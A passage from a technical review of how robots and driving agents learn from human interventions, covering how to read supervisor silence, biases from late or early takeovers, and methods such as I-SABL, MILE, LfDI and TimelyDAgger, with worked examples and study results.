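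- The supervisor may have noticed the error too late to act. Strictly, this is not silence, because the person could not have intervened, but the log looks the same.

Behaviour that a supervisor tolerates is permitted by definition, so a lack of intervention due to tolerance is good evidence about the boundary of permitted behaviour. It doesn't show nearly as well what the agent should do, because a driving agent that copies everything its supervisor let pass will learn to drive as badly as the supervisor tolerates.

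Waiting is probably common. The participants in *Q-OIL* were to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and a person can only judge progress after watching for a while. They may therefore have already disliked some of the robot's behaviour before they took over. The same is true if a person reacts late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that earlier methods did not allow for late reactions. People may also react more slowly as they come to trust the agent, in which case *q* falls over time.

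*Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) provides experimental evidence that silence depends on more than the agent's behaviour. In one study, 71 people played the video game Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and could press a key at any time to give it positive or negative feedback. The robot reminded some of them to give feedback shortly before it changed its strategy and others shortly afterwards. In the ten seconds after the earlier reminder, people who had heard it gave 22.3 signals a minute, while those who had not yet been reminded gave 6.9, although the robot was playing in the same way. Much of the second group's silence therefore did not reflect their opinion of the robot's play. But 83.5 per cent of the feedback in the study was positive, so the reminder may mainly have prompted praise, and people may need less prompting to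 stop a robot that is about to break something.

### When silence is criticism

The calculations so far assume that people speak up when something is wrong. Some people instead respond when something is right and stay silent when it is wrong, like a dog trainer who gives treats but never scolds.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model that covers both habits. A trainer watches an action and judges whether it was correct, making a mistake with probability ε. If the trainer thinks it was correct, he or she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If the trainer thinks it was incorrect, he or she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise gives a punishment. The probability of silence is therefore

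- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after an incorrect action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who usually rewards and seldom punishes might have a μ⁺ of 0.1, a μ⁻ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.05. This trainer stays silent after 14 per cent of correct actions and 86 per cent of incorrect ones, so silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. If the trainer instead seldom rewards and usually punishes, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, silence divides those odds by about six. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is uninformative. A supervisor who can only stop the agent has a μ⁺ of 1, so *q* = (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) and *f* = ε(1 − μ⁻).

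Loftin and colleagues studied people's training habits by asking them to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats that approached from the four edges of a screen. Trainers could reward, punish or do nothing. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of the incorrect ones. In a second set of sessions, with paid online workers, a robot, a snake or an arrow sometimes replaced the dog.

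| Trainer usually responds to | Volunteers' sessions | Online workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct and incorrect actions | 93 | 446 |
| Correct actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Incorrect actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

The trainer mainly used silence as approval in only 10 of these 746 sessions. The volunteers are not typical, because Loftin and colleagues recruited some from dog-training groups, and people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards in the first volunteer study. But correct-only trainers also greatly outnumbered incorrect-only ones among the online workers.

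The dog's trainers had a reward button, but most people who supervise a robot can only take over or stop it. They cannot withhold praise they have no way to give, so this finding does not mean that their silence is usually criticism. The finding matters for systems that accept both praise and criticism, such as a robot with buttons for good and bad.

A trainer's habits may also change. In the first volunteer study, trainers had changed strategy by the end of about 15 per cent of sessions, most often because those who had relied on rewards began to punish as well. One participant let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones. That person's silence after an error showed patience at first but would have been closer to approval by the end.

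#### Inferring the trainer's habit

Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL, needs the two silence rates in advance. Their second, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has settled which action is correct in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct or incorrect actions there, then apply the answer elsewhere. For each situation, I-SABL chooses the action with the highest value of

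α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where α is positive. β is positive if this trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Most of these trainers relied on rewards, so they often gave no feedback, and I-SABL could learn from that silence.

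Loftin and colleagues then used simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 candidate policies to measure how much a wrong assumption slows learning. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy.

| Trainer responds to | Silence inferred (I-SABL) | Silence ignored | Silence read as disapproval | Silence read as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44.4 | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
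| Correct actions only | 68.7 | 152.8 | 65.0 | Usually failed |
| Incorrect actions only | 76.2 | 190.9 | Usually failed | 51.3 |

When the trainer used silence consistently, an agent that ignored it learned two to four times slower, but still learned. An agent that gave silence the opposite meaning usually didn't learn at all. The trainer in the bottom row is the closest to a supervisor who only intervenes. With that trainer, an agent that correctly read silence as approval needed just 11.1 explicit responses on average, counting both rewards and punishments. However, these trainers followed the algorithm's own model of feedback, and the algorithm was given their error rate.

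#### Telling people what their silence will mean

Telling people how an agent will interpret their silence might remove the ambiguity. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. People were silent about 30 per cent of the time. They first judged the games without guidance about silence. Half then learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same games again, mirrored to prevent recognition. A learning program then used each set of judgements over 1,000 games.

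| Teachers' instructions | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| No guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Silence will count as good | 447 | 371 |
| Silence will count as bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their judgements less useful, and on the second board it removed more than two-thirds of the benefit of having a teacher. The other group also watched twice and its scores hardly fell, so fatigue or boredom with the second viewing can't be the main reason.

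With the unguided judgements, the program learned better when it treated silence as good than when it treated it as bad. The experiment can't show whether this was because the teachers were silent when they approved or because a high share of the recorded moves were good, which has the same effect as a favourable prior in the calculation above. The recorded games were much better than random play, so assuming that any recorded move was good would usually be right. Cederborg and colleagues also tried marking every recorded move as good without using the teachers, and this worked significantly better than marking every move as bad. Treating silence as good even worked better for the teachers who had been told that it would count as bad.

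### Modelling the choice to intervene

Another approach is to model why a person would step in at all. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that a person who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or speak to it, and that this choice is informative. Korkmaz and Bıyık apply similar reasoning to the choice between intervening and doing nothing. In their method, MILE, the supervisor steps in with probability

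Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*_h) − expected *Q* of the robot's action − *c*)

*Q* is the value of an action, *a*_h is the person's own action and *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The supervisor has to rely on an expectation because a robot can't show a person every action before carrying it out.

When intervening takes more effort *c*, for example because the control is awkward to reach, silence is weaker evidence that the robot's action was good, and an intervention is stronger evidence that it was bad. Suppose that a good robot action is as valuable as the person's own, a bad one is worth 2 points less, and the person predicts both correctly. If *c* is 1, the person steps in on 84 per cent of bad actions and 16 per cent of good ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that the action was bad by 0.19, and an intervention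 multiplies them by about 5. If *c* is 3, the rates are 16 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Silence then multiplies the odds by only 0.84, and an intervention multiplies them by more than 100.

The robot doesn't know *Q*. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*), so that a difference between two values equals the difference between the logarithms of the two actions' probabilities. They can then replace *Q* with the policy they are training. A second neural network represents what the person expects the robot to do. Training minimises

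λ*J*₁ + (1 − λ)*J*₂

with λ set to 0.5. *J*₁ penalises wrong predictions of whether the person would intervene, and covers every step. *J*₂ is an ordinary copying loss on the person's actions during takeovers.

When nobody intervenes at a step, training on *J*₁ lowers the predicted probability of an intervention. It can do this by making the robot's expected action more likely under the policy, but only until stepping in no longer looks worthwhile. This puts less pressure on the policy than Intervention Weighted Regression, which trains it to copy whatever the robot did. Training can also lower the predicted probability by revising the second network, as if the person had expected something better from the robot, in which case the policy learns less from the silence.

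MILE did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks after a single round of training. When trained on two of the tasks for 20 rounds of one episode each, it matched the expert supervising it within 10 rounds and then surpassed it. But the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so the method's assumptions about what non-intervention meant were exactly right. The competing methods also started without demonstrations. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied some on one task, the imitation methods became competitive.

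The tests with people are more persuasive. A real robot arm had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box, which its initial policy could not do. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm trained with MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while other methods of learning from the takeovers barely improved the policy. In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task without being told how often to step in, and they intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that they would not intervene.

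Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model, MILE, uses only the current state, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether a failure is recoverable. They also acknowledge that it assumes people know what the robot is likely to do. If a supervisor doesn't intervene because they wrongly expect the robot to brake, MILE will count this as approval of an action they didn't foresee.

### Approval or missing data?

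Existing methods mostly take one side or the other: EIL counts early silence as approval, and HG-DAgger in effect treats it as missing data. In the probability model, these are two settings of the same quantity. Each silence adds

ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*))

to the logarithm of the odds that the behaviour is permitted. If *q* is 1, this is infinite and one silence settles the matter. If *q* equals *f*, it is zero and the agent loses nothing by discarding the silence.

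The argument for ignoring silence is that it can make an agent overconfident. After two silences, an agent that assumes a *q* of 0.9 will put the probability that a behaviour is forbidden at 1 per cent. If the true *q* is 0.2, the correct figure is 39 per cent. More data may not correct the mistake, because supervisors miss the violations that are hard to see, rather than a random selection, and will probably miss them again next time. The agent then repeatedly mistakes silence for approval of the same behaviours.

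An agent that learns only from stops can't tell a dangerous behaviour from a common one. Suppose the vehicle holds course at 2 metres on 1,000 occasions and the supervisor stops it needlessly on 1 per cent of them. The ten stops look like strong evidence against the behaviour only if the agent ignores the 990 times the supervisor did not intervene. If the behaviour were forbidden, even a supervisor who caught only a fifth of violations would have stopped it about 200 times, so the lack of stops shows that the ten were false alarms.

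An agent is right to treat silence as approval when the supervisor was watching, had time to act, could intervene easily and had agreed to stop anything unacceptable. Saunders and colleagues came close to these conditions by having a person check every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. The agent is right to treat silence as missing data when the supervisor was away or could not see it, and for the last moments before a takeover, when the person may already have been reacting. Most supervision falls between these extremes, and Pronovost and colleagues argue that a learning method should improve the agent's policy whether or not interventions are highly informative.

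In those cases the agent needs an estimate of *q*. One way is to replay known mistakes in a simulator and count how many the supervisor catches, although people who expect a test may watch more closely than usual. Another is to track the supervisor's attention directly. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) argue that interactive learning methods typically assume continuous supervision, which is unlikely over long periods. They instead adapt the robot's exploration to the supervisor's attention. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) tested a later version in a human study, reported in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*. People completed 77.5 per cent more work of their own than with its predecessor, and the robot performed no worse despite receiving 48.5 per cent less feedback.

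## How does the timing of an intervention bias what the agent infers?

Supervisors seldom take control at the exact moment an agent leaves the permitted region. They may notice late, wait to see whether the agent recovers, or step in early because they expect trouble. An agent that assumes perfect timing will misplace the region's boundary, and further interventions from the same supervisor may repeat the error instead of correcting it.

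### What prompts a takeover

The most detailed data on when people step in come from *Q-OIL*. Eight participants each did one training run on each of three tasks, and the 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants had used remote-controlled robots before. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand controller. To judge the robot's behaviour at each step, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and estimated the value of every state. A state's value was higher the sooner the reference policy would finish the task from there.

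Simulated supervisors, such as the value-based one in RLIF, usually step in when the agent's current action looks much worse than their own. Real people did not behave like this. Compared with the best action available, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they left it alone. The difference lay in the robot's recent progress, which the researchers measured as the change in value over the previous *k* steps:

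*V**(*s*_t) − *V**(*s*_{t−k})

Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen. A gripper that hovers beside a can for two seconds may never make a clearly bad move, but the person watching loses patience. No single step then caused the takeover, so a method that attributes it to one action will pick that action more or less arbitrarily.

The pattern held for every participant and task, but it partly reflects the participants' instructions to watch for slow progress. People told to prevent harm while supervising a car or a kitchen robot might well react to a single dangerous action.

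The researchers built a simulated supervisor from this finding. It steps in with probability α if progress over the last *k* steps is below a limit δ, and with probability β otherwise. They fitted one set of parameters to all the participants and tasks, trying values of *k* up to 32, and then tested the model on held-out human data. In the table, precision is the share of predicted interventions that people made, and recall is the share of people's interventions that the model predicted.

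| Simulated supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in at random, as often as people did | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Reacts to a bad action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

Stalled progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than four out of five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. Much of why people intervene when they do remains unexplained.

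The researchers also tested whether the simulated supervisors would favour the same learning methods as real people. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates. Of the three simulated supervisors, only the progress-based one reproduced the human ranking exactly. This is weaker evidence than a perfect correlation suggests, because there were only six methods and three of them were versions of the same algorithm. Two others failed to learn in the time allowed, so the order of those two may have been largely luck.

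### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

If the cause of a takeover is spread over an unknown stretch, a learning method can avoid assigning blame at all, as *Q-OIL* does. It gives the agent a small bonus for every step in which the person is in control, as a hint about where to explore. The bonus is only a hint because the corrections were often poor. A typical corrective action left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from finishing as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal than before.

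A simple bonus would teach the agent to get into trouble so that somebody rescues it, because reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it. In the drifting vehicle example, holding course at 5 metres leads to a takeover at 6 metres, where the bonus begins. Part of the bonus would therefore be credited to holding course at 5 metres, and then to holding course at 4.

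*Q-OIL* prevents this with two separate value estimates. One, *Q*_TD, learns from the task's own reward and never includes the bonus. The other, *Q*_Opt, guides the policy and learns towards the target

*r* + bonus + γ*Q*_TD(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The value of the future comes from *Q*_TD, so the bonus applies only to steps in which the person acted. In simulation, the success rate hardly changed as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, it fell as the bonus grew.

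On two real tasks for a two-armed robot, the method completed 50 per cent of attempts at putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket and 70 per cent at pouring coffee beans. The same algorithm without the bonus completed 0 and 30 per cent. The pouring figures come from only ten attempts each. The method draws no negative evidence from the takeover, so it needs a task reward from another source. This keeps it from blaming the wrong earlier step, but also from learning where the boundary lies.

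### How long people take to react

Research on automated cars gives some idea of how late an intervention may be. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on drivers who resume control when the car asks them to. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10 per cent. In a meta-analysis it cites, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, takeover time averaged only 1.14 seconds.

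Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take far longer, so the typical delay is shorter than these averages. The delay also depends on the situation. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A learner that ignored this difference might conclude that people tolerate more in heavy traffic, when they are just slower to act.

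These figures all measure the delay from a request, not from an agent's error. The supervisor of a learning agent usually gets no request and must notice the error unaided. But that supervisor is supposed to be watching, while many drivers in the experiments were reading or on the phone. Intervention delays for robots could therefore be shorter or longer than these.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers that drivers began themselves on real roads, in cars that controlled speed and steering while the driver supervised. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and left out those that began a turn or a planned lane change. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began to do so before the system switched off, but the median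 lead was only 0.08 seconds. A log that dates the takeover from the switch-off is therefore slightly late, but not by enough to matter much.

In 2,031 of these events, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Many of the most dangerous states therefore occurred while the person was driving, and a learner that treats every state in a human recovery as acceptable will misjudge them. EIL has a setting that marks the start of a recovery as bad, but Spencer and colleagues left it at zero, which they found worked well enough with a skilled driver.

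Wang and Zhou also found a sign that drivers respond to how the car's approach to the vehicle ahead develops. They simulated how a typical person would have braked over the previous second and compared this with what the car did. The more the car's closing speed, relative to the gap, exceeded the simulated driver's, the more likely the real driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. Adding this measure only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over.

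### Late and early stops

Suppose the boundary for the drifting vehicle is at 6 metres and the vehicle moves outwards at 0.5 metres per second. If the supervisor stops it 1.5 seconds after it crosses, the log records a stop at 6.75 metres. An agent that assumes the vehicle was stopped at the boundary will place the boundary 0.75 metres too far out. If the agent records 20 steps per second, the log also contains 30 steps beyond the boundary without an intervention. An agent that treats the absence of an intervention as approval will count those steps as further evidence that the boundary is farther out than it is.

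A cautious supervisor causes the opposite error. If he or she steps in two seconds before the vehicle would cross, the stop occurs at 5 metres and the boundary appears a metre too far in. In general, the stop occurs at

*b* + *v*(*d* − *m*)

where *b* is the true boundary, *v* is the speed of the drift, *d* is the supervisor's delay and *m* is the safety margin in seconds that he or she aims for. A supervisor who aims to act two seconds ahead but takes 1.5 seconds to do so will stop the vehicle at 5.75 metres. The two errors partly cancel, but only by luck.

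Both errors grow with speed.

| Speed of drift | Stop by a supervisor 1.5 seconds late | Stop by a supervisor 2 seconds early |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 6.75 metres | 5 metres |
| 1 metre per second | 7.5 metres | 4 metres |
| 2 metres per second | 9 metres | 2 metres |

An agent would infer from the late supervisor's stops that a fast drift is acceptable further out than a slow one, which is absurd. It would infer the reverse from the early supervisor's stops, and would be half right. The early supervisor doesn't tolerate holding an outward course at 5 metres, but might accept the vehicle travelling parallel to the line at that distance, so the agent would be wrong to conclude that the position itself is forbidden. The permitted region is defined over states and actions together, so it can capture this distinction, but an agent that learns only about states will lose it.

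An agent could detect the bias by comparing stops at different speeds. If the distance at each of the late supervisor's stops is plotted against speed, the points lie on a straight line that passes through 6 metres at zero speed, and its slope is the delay of 1.5 seconds. If the delay never changed, two stops at different speeds would be enough to find both the distance at zero speed and the delay. Real delays vary widely, so an agent would need many stops and some confidence that people don't react faster when the vehicle moves faster.

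Averaging more stops at the same speed does not remove the bias from delayed reactions. Suppose the true boundary is at 6 metres, the agent moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the supervisor's delays are 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds in equal shares. The stops then fall at 6.25, 6.5 and 7.5 metres. Their average is 6.75, and a thousand more such stops would only make the agent more confident in that wrong estimate. The median, 6.5, is less affected by the slowest reactions. The innermost stop is closer still to the boundary, but it is a poor choice if the supervisor is sometimes early, because a single early stop would then set the estimate.

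The late error is easier to correct than the early one. An agent that believes the boundary is at 6.75 metres may settle into travelling at a steady 6.5 metres. However long the supervisor takes to respond, the stop will still occur at 6.5 metres, and the agent will learn from it that its estimate was wrong. An agent that believes the boundary is at 5 metres never goes beyond it, so the supervisor has no occasion to show that 5.5 metres is fine. The late error is worse until it is corrected, though, because the agent is travelling in the forbidden region.

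### What a fixed window gets wrong

Methods that label the steps before an intervention as bad need a window length, and a fixed length is right for only one delay between the mistake and the intervention. For example, if the agent records 20 steps per second, a 1.5-second window marks the last 30 steps as bad.

| When the supervisor steps in | Bad steps before the takeover | Innocent steps marked bad | Bad steps left outside the window |
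|---|---|---|---|
| Before any error | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 seconds after the error | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.5 seconds after | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 seconds after | 60 | 0 | 30 |

A longer window would catch the bad steps missed in the last row, but it would also mark more acceptable steps as bad in the first two. EIL counts steps outside the window as good enough, which includes part of the mistake when the supervisor is slow to intervene.

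Spencer and colleagues did not account separately for the expert's reaction time when they set EIL's window, because they expected it to be much shorter than the window. They also expected a poorly chosen window to do limited harm, with performance declining smoothly towards HG-DAgger's. Later results with slower supervisors were sometimes much worse than Spencer and colleagues had expected.

### Learning from delayed interventions

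Zhu and colleagues designed a method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), for supervisors who often intervene late. In their driving experiments, the human expert sometimes failed to react in time, sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. These delays arose naturally rather than through simulation.

They model the expert as someone whose dissatisfaction builds up. Let *c** be the cost that the expert privately assigns to an action in a state. The expert steps in when the total cost over the last *w* steps exceeds an intervention threshold α:

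*c**(*s*_{t−w}, *a*_{t−w}) + … + *c**(*s*_t, *a*_t) > α

An expert with a higher threshold intervenes later. Suppose the drifting vehicle moves outward one metre per second, and holding course adds an error of 1 at 4 metres, 2 at 5, 3 at 6 and 4 at 7, with none closer in. The accumulated error is then 1, 3, 6 and 10. An attentive expert with a threshold of 2 intervenes at 5 metres, one with a threshold of 5 at 6 metres, and one with a threshold of 9 at 7 metres. A single severe error can also exceed the threshold immediately. The *Q-OIL* study gives the model some support because its participants also reacted to a stretch of behaviour, although it measured lost progress rather than accumulated error.

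People can't state their thresholds as numbers, but Zhu and colleagues assume that they can judge afterwards roughly how late they were. The expert gives each intervention one of four labels:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
2. The agent had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. The run would have ended without immediate intervention.
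4. The agent had already crashed, or the expert could no longer prevent it.

LfDI uses these labels to compare pairs of segments, each *w* steps long. A segment that ended in an intervention at level 3 must have exceeded what level 3 allows. A segment that the expert let pass at level 2 must have stayed within that level's stricter limit, so the first segment was worse. LfDI makes no comparison if the levels are reversed, because a minor mistake that an attentive expert stopped at once may have been less serious than something a distracted expert let pass.

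A neural network then learns a cost for each step, so that the totals reproduce these comparisons. If *C*_i and *C*_j are the learned totals for two segments, the predicted probability that segment *i* was worse is

exp(*C*_i) / (exp(*C*_i) + exp(*C*_j))

This lets the method distribute blame among the steps in a long window. Holding course at 2 metres occurs both in segments that led to interventions and in segments that didn't, so raising its penalty would improve some predictions and worsen others. Holding course at 5 metres occurs mostly before interventions, so the method can raise its penalty. The method still needs enough segments without interventions for the harmless steps to appear in them.

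The comparisons alone were not enough, so Zhu and colleagues also added random noise to the expert's own actions and trained the network to assign each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise, which tied the costs to a sensible scale. They then retrained the policy to copy the expert where the expert acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

#### What delay costs

To measure the effect of delay by itself, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of interventions on a simulated humanoid robot. A program played the expert, because the robot is too hard for a person to control. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in with little delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with long delay, which is about 20 per cent lower than with little delay.

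This loss arose because the corrections were less useful: as Zhu and colleagues explain, they showed how to recover from a large error but not how to correct a small one early. Mislabelled steps can't explain the loss, since HG-DAgger doesn't label what happened before a takeover.

On the long-delay data, LfDI reached 3,863, recovering about three-fifths of the loss. EIL reached only 2,433, well below HG-DAgger. This test suited LfDI because the simulated expert intervened based on accumulated error, as LfDI assumes.

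Human experts supervised the agent in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of test runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

On the highway, EIL drove fastest and never completed a run safely. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that behavior is good whenever the expert doesn't intervene. The expert was often late, so this assumption made the learned costs too optimistic. They had tried to make the comparison fair by testing different ways of labeling EIL's data. Marking all of the last 30 steps before an intervention as bad worked poorly, and so did counting everything outside a short window as good, so they counted as good only the steps more than 30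 before an intervention. On the other two tasks EIL did slightly better than HG-DAgger, so its assumption isn't always disastrous.

LfDI had help that the other methods lacked, from the lateness labels and from extra runs without a supervisor, in which every crash counted as level 4. Without the extra runs, its highway rate rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Without the noise-based costs, it rose to 0.99, so the comparisons alone would have achieved almost nothing. The highway task also supplied more than 2,200 interventions, the most of any experiment, which is a lot for a method meant to exploit sparse feedback.

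The quality of the labels also mattered. Before each run, the expert received a target level of lateness, which rose as the policy improved. When Zhu and colleagues used this target instead of the expert's own report of how late each intervention was, the rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. That is still better than HG-DAgger's 0.85, so even a rough estimate of the delay helps. But the increase suggests that supervisors who misremember how late they intervened could undo much of the benefit.

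### Eager and passive supervisors

Timing also determines which states the agent visits. Spencer and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated expert five different intervention thresholds from −1 to 1, where a lower threshold means the expert intervenes more readily. When they compared the learners after 200 time steps, an intermediate threshold had worked best.

The most eager expert prevented the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, and had to do more of the driving. If the threshold for intervening kept falling, the expert would always be in control and the method would become ordinary behavioral cloning. The most passive expert seldom stepped in, so the car received little correction and few examples of recovery, and it would receive none if the expert never intervened.

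This experiment concerns efficiency more than bias. Each threshold defined a different permitted region, and each expert enforced its own region without delay, so none gave misleading evidence about its standards. A human supervisor who is eager or passive probably causes both inefficiency and bias. An early stop at 5 metres leads the agent to place the boundary too far in and prevents it from learning what happens at 5.5 metres.

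### Handing control back late

People can also misjudge when to end a takeover. Suppose the supervisor takes over at 6 metres, needs three seconds to steer back to 3 metres, and then keeps driving along the road for six more seconds. Two-thirds of the recorded correction is ordinary driving that the agent could already do. An agent that copies all of it equally will train mostly on behaviour that needed no correction. If it also treats human control as a sign of a forbidden state, it will learn that ordinary positions near the line are forbidden.

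In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), a program decides both when to call on the operator and when to return control to the policy. It compares the camera images and the robot's next planned movements with recordings of successful runs. If two plans in a row have no good match, the operator takes over. The policy keeps making plans in the background, and once two in a row match again, the policy regains control. The two decisions use separate limits so control doesn't flip back and forth.

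Tang and Zhi compared this automatic switching with manual switching, in which the operator chose when to take over and when to hand back, on seven real tasks for a two-armed robot. After two rounds of training, the average success rate was 80.0 per cent with automatic switching and 68.6 per cent with manual switching, though manual switching did better on two tasks, by one trial out of 25. The operator was in control for an average of 122.9 seconds per task with automatic switching and 179.9 with manual. Tang and Zhi explain the difference by the unneeded extra control at the end of manual corrections, which diluted the useful part. That is plausible, but the two versions also differed in when takeovers began, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from handing back sooner.

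Control can also return to the agent too soon. When Tang and Zhi removed the check on planned movements and relied on the images alone, only 56 per cent of the returns in a box-opening test came after the operator had properly completed the recovery. The scene looked right again before the robot was ready to continue. A correction cut short in this way omits its last steps, and the agent may immediately need rescuing again.

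### Choosing the moment for the sake of the data

A system that requests help can time a takeover to produce the most useful training data, but that time may not be the one that locates the boundary. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how takeover timing affects training, using a simulated robot that could already open a drawer but could not grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. The expert was a program that finished the task once it took over. The study compared six fixed takeover times, training on the same number of expert actions for each. The robot's success rate after training was 42 per cent when the expert took over immediately and 78 per cent when it took over at step 80.

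If the expert takes over immediately, much of their effort goes into opening the drawer, which the robot didn't need to learn. If they take over very late, the robot has already gone wrong, and the correction may miss part of the skill the robot lacks. Zhao and colleagues measured this as the share of the expert's actions that dealt with the part of the task that had changed. Methods with a higher share generally produced better policies, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 across 15 combinations of task and model.

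Their method, TimelyDAgger, estimates from the correction itself whether the takeover came at a good moment. The robot requests help when its internal features depart too far from those in successful demonstrations. After each takeover, the program looks at the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the program concludes that the request came late and lowers the threshold for the next one. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, it concludes that the request came early and raises the threshold. The update is

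γ ← γ exp(−β*y*)

where γ is here the threshold for requesting help, β sets the size of the adjustment, and *y* is 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 if neither sign appears.

Unlike LfDI, this needs no report from the expert. However, the sign of lateness is only a rule of thumb, and it can fail with the drifting vehicle. Any supervisor who steers back towards the line reverses the vehicle's outward movement, even if they take over exactly at the boundary. If the reversal was large enough to register, the program would count every such takeover as late and keep moving the requests earlier.

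TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. But its human-gated competitor was also a program, and it took over only after a predefined failure, so its poor results are better evidence of the effect of late takeovers than of what an attentive person would achieve.

#### Taking over while a correction can still work

In fast driving, a takeover that comes too late to help the agent learn may also be too late to keep the car safe. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) uses short simulations to decide when the expert should take over. When its program predicts a collision, it first checks whether emergency braking along the planned path would prevent it. If so, the learner stays in control and gains experience of a risky situation. If braking is no longer enough but a change of path or speed would still work, the expert, also a program, takes over.

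The usable interval is short. Between 1.6 and 2 seconds before a collision, the expert could find a plan free of predicted collisions in 95.4 per cent of cases, but in the last 0.4 seconds this fell to 58.0 per cent. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the vehicle or person that had prompted the takeover from 11.1 to 28.0 per cent. Taking over earlier brought no clear improvement. Human drivers who take 1.14 seconds on average to respond to a request would often miss such a moment, unless they saw the danger coming.

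Zhong and colleagues also found that the timing of takeovers affected what the policy learned. The full method completed 73.3 per cent of test routes, compared with 67.3 per cent for the original policy. Without the data from these well-timed takeovers, the method's success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Some of that fall reflected having less data, but when the researchers cut the full dataset to the same size, the policy trained on it still scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained without those takeovers.

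They handled late interventions differently in a separate set of runs, where the expert took over only after a crash or another violation. For each moment in the two seconds before the failure, the program worked out what the expert would have done and used that as a training example. This gave the agent the early corrections that the takeover came too late to provide. Removing these examples lowered the success rate by 5.6 points. A programmed expert can supply them easily, but a person would have to label the recording afterwards, without control of the car, and the students in Laskey and colleagues' experiment did that badly.

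## Does an agent that avoids interventions learn the rule behind them?

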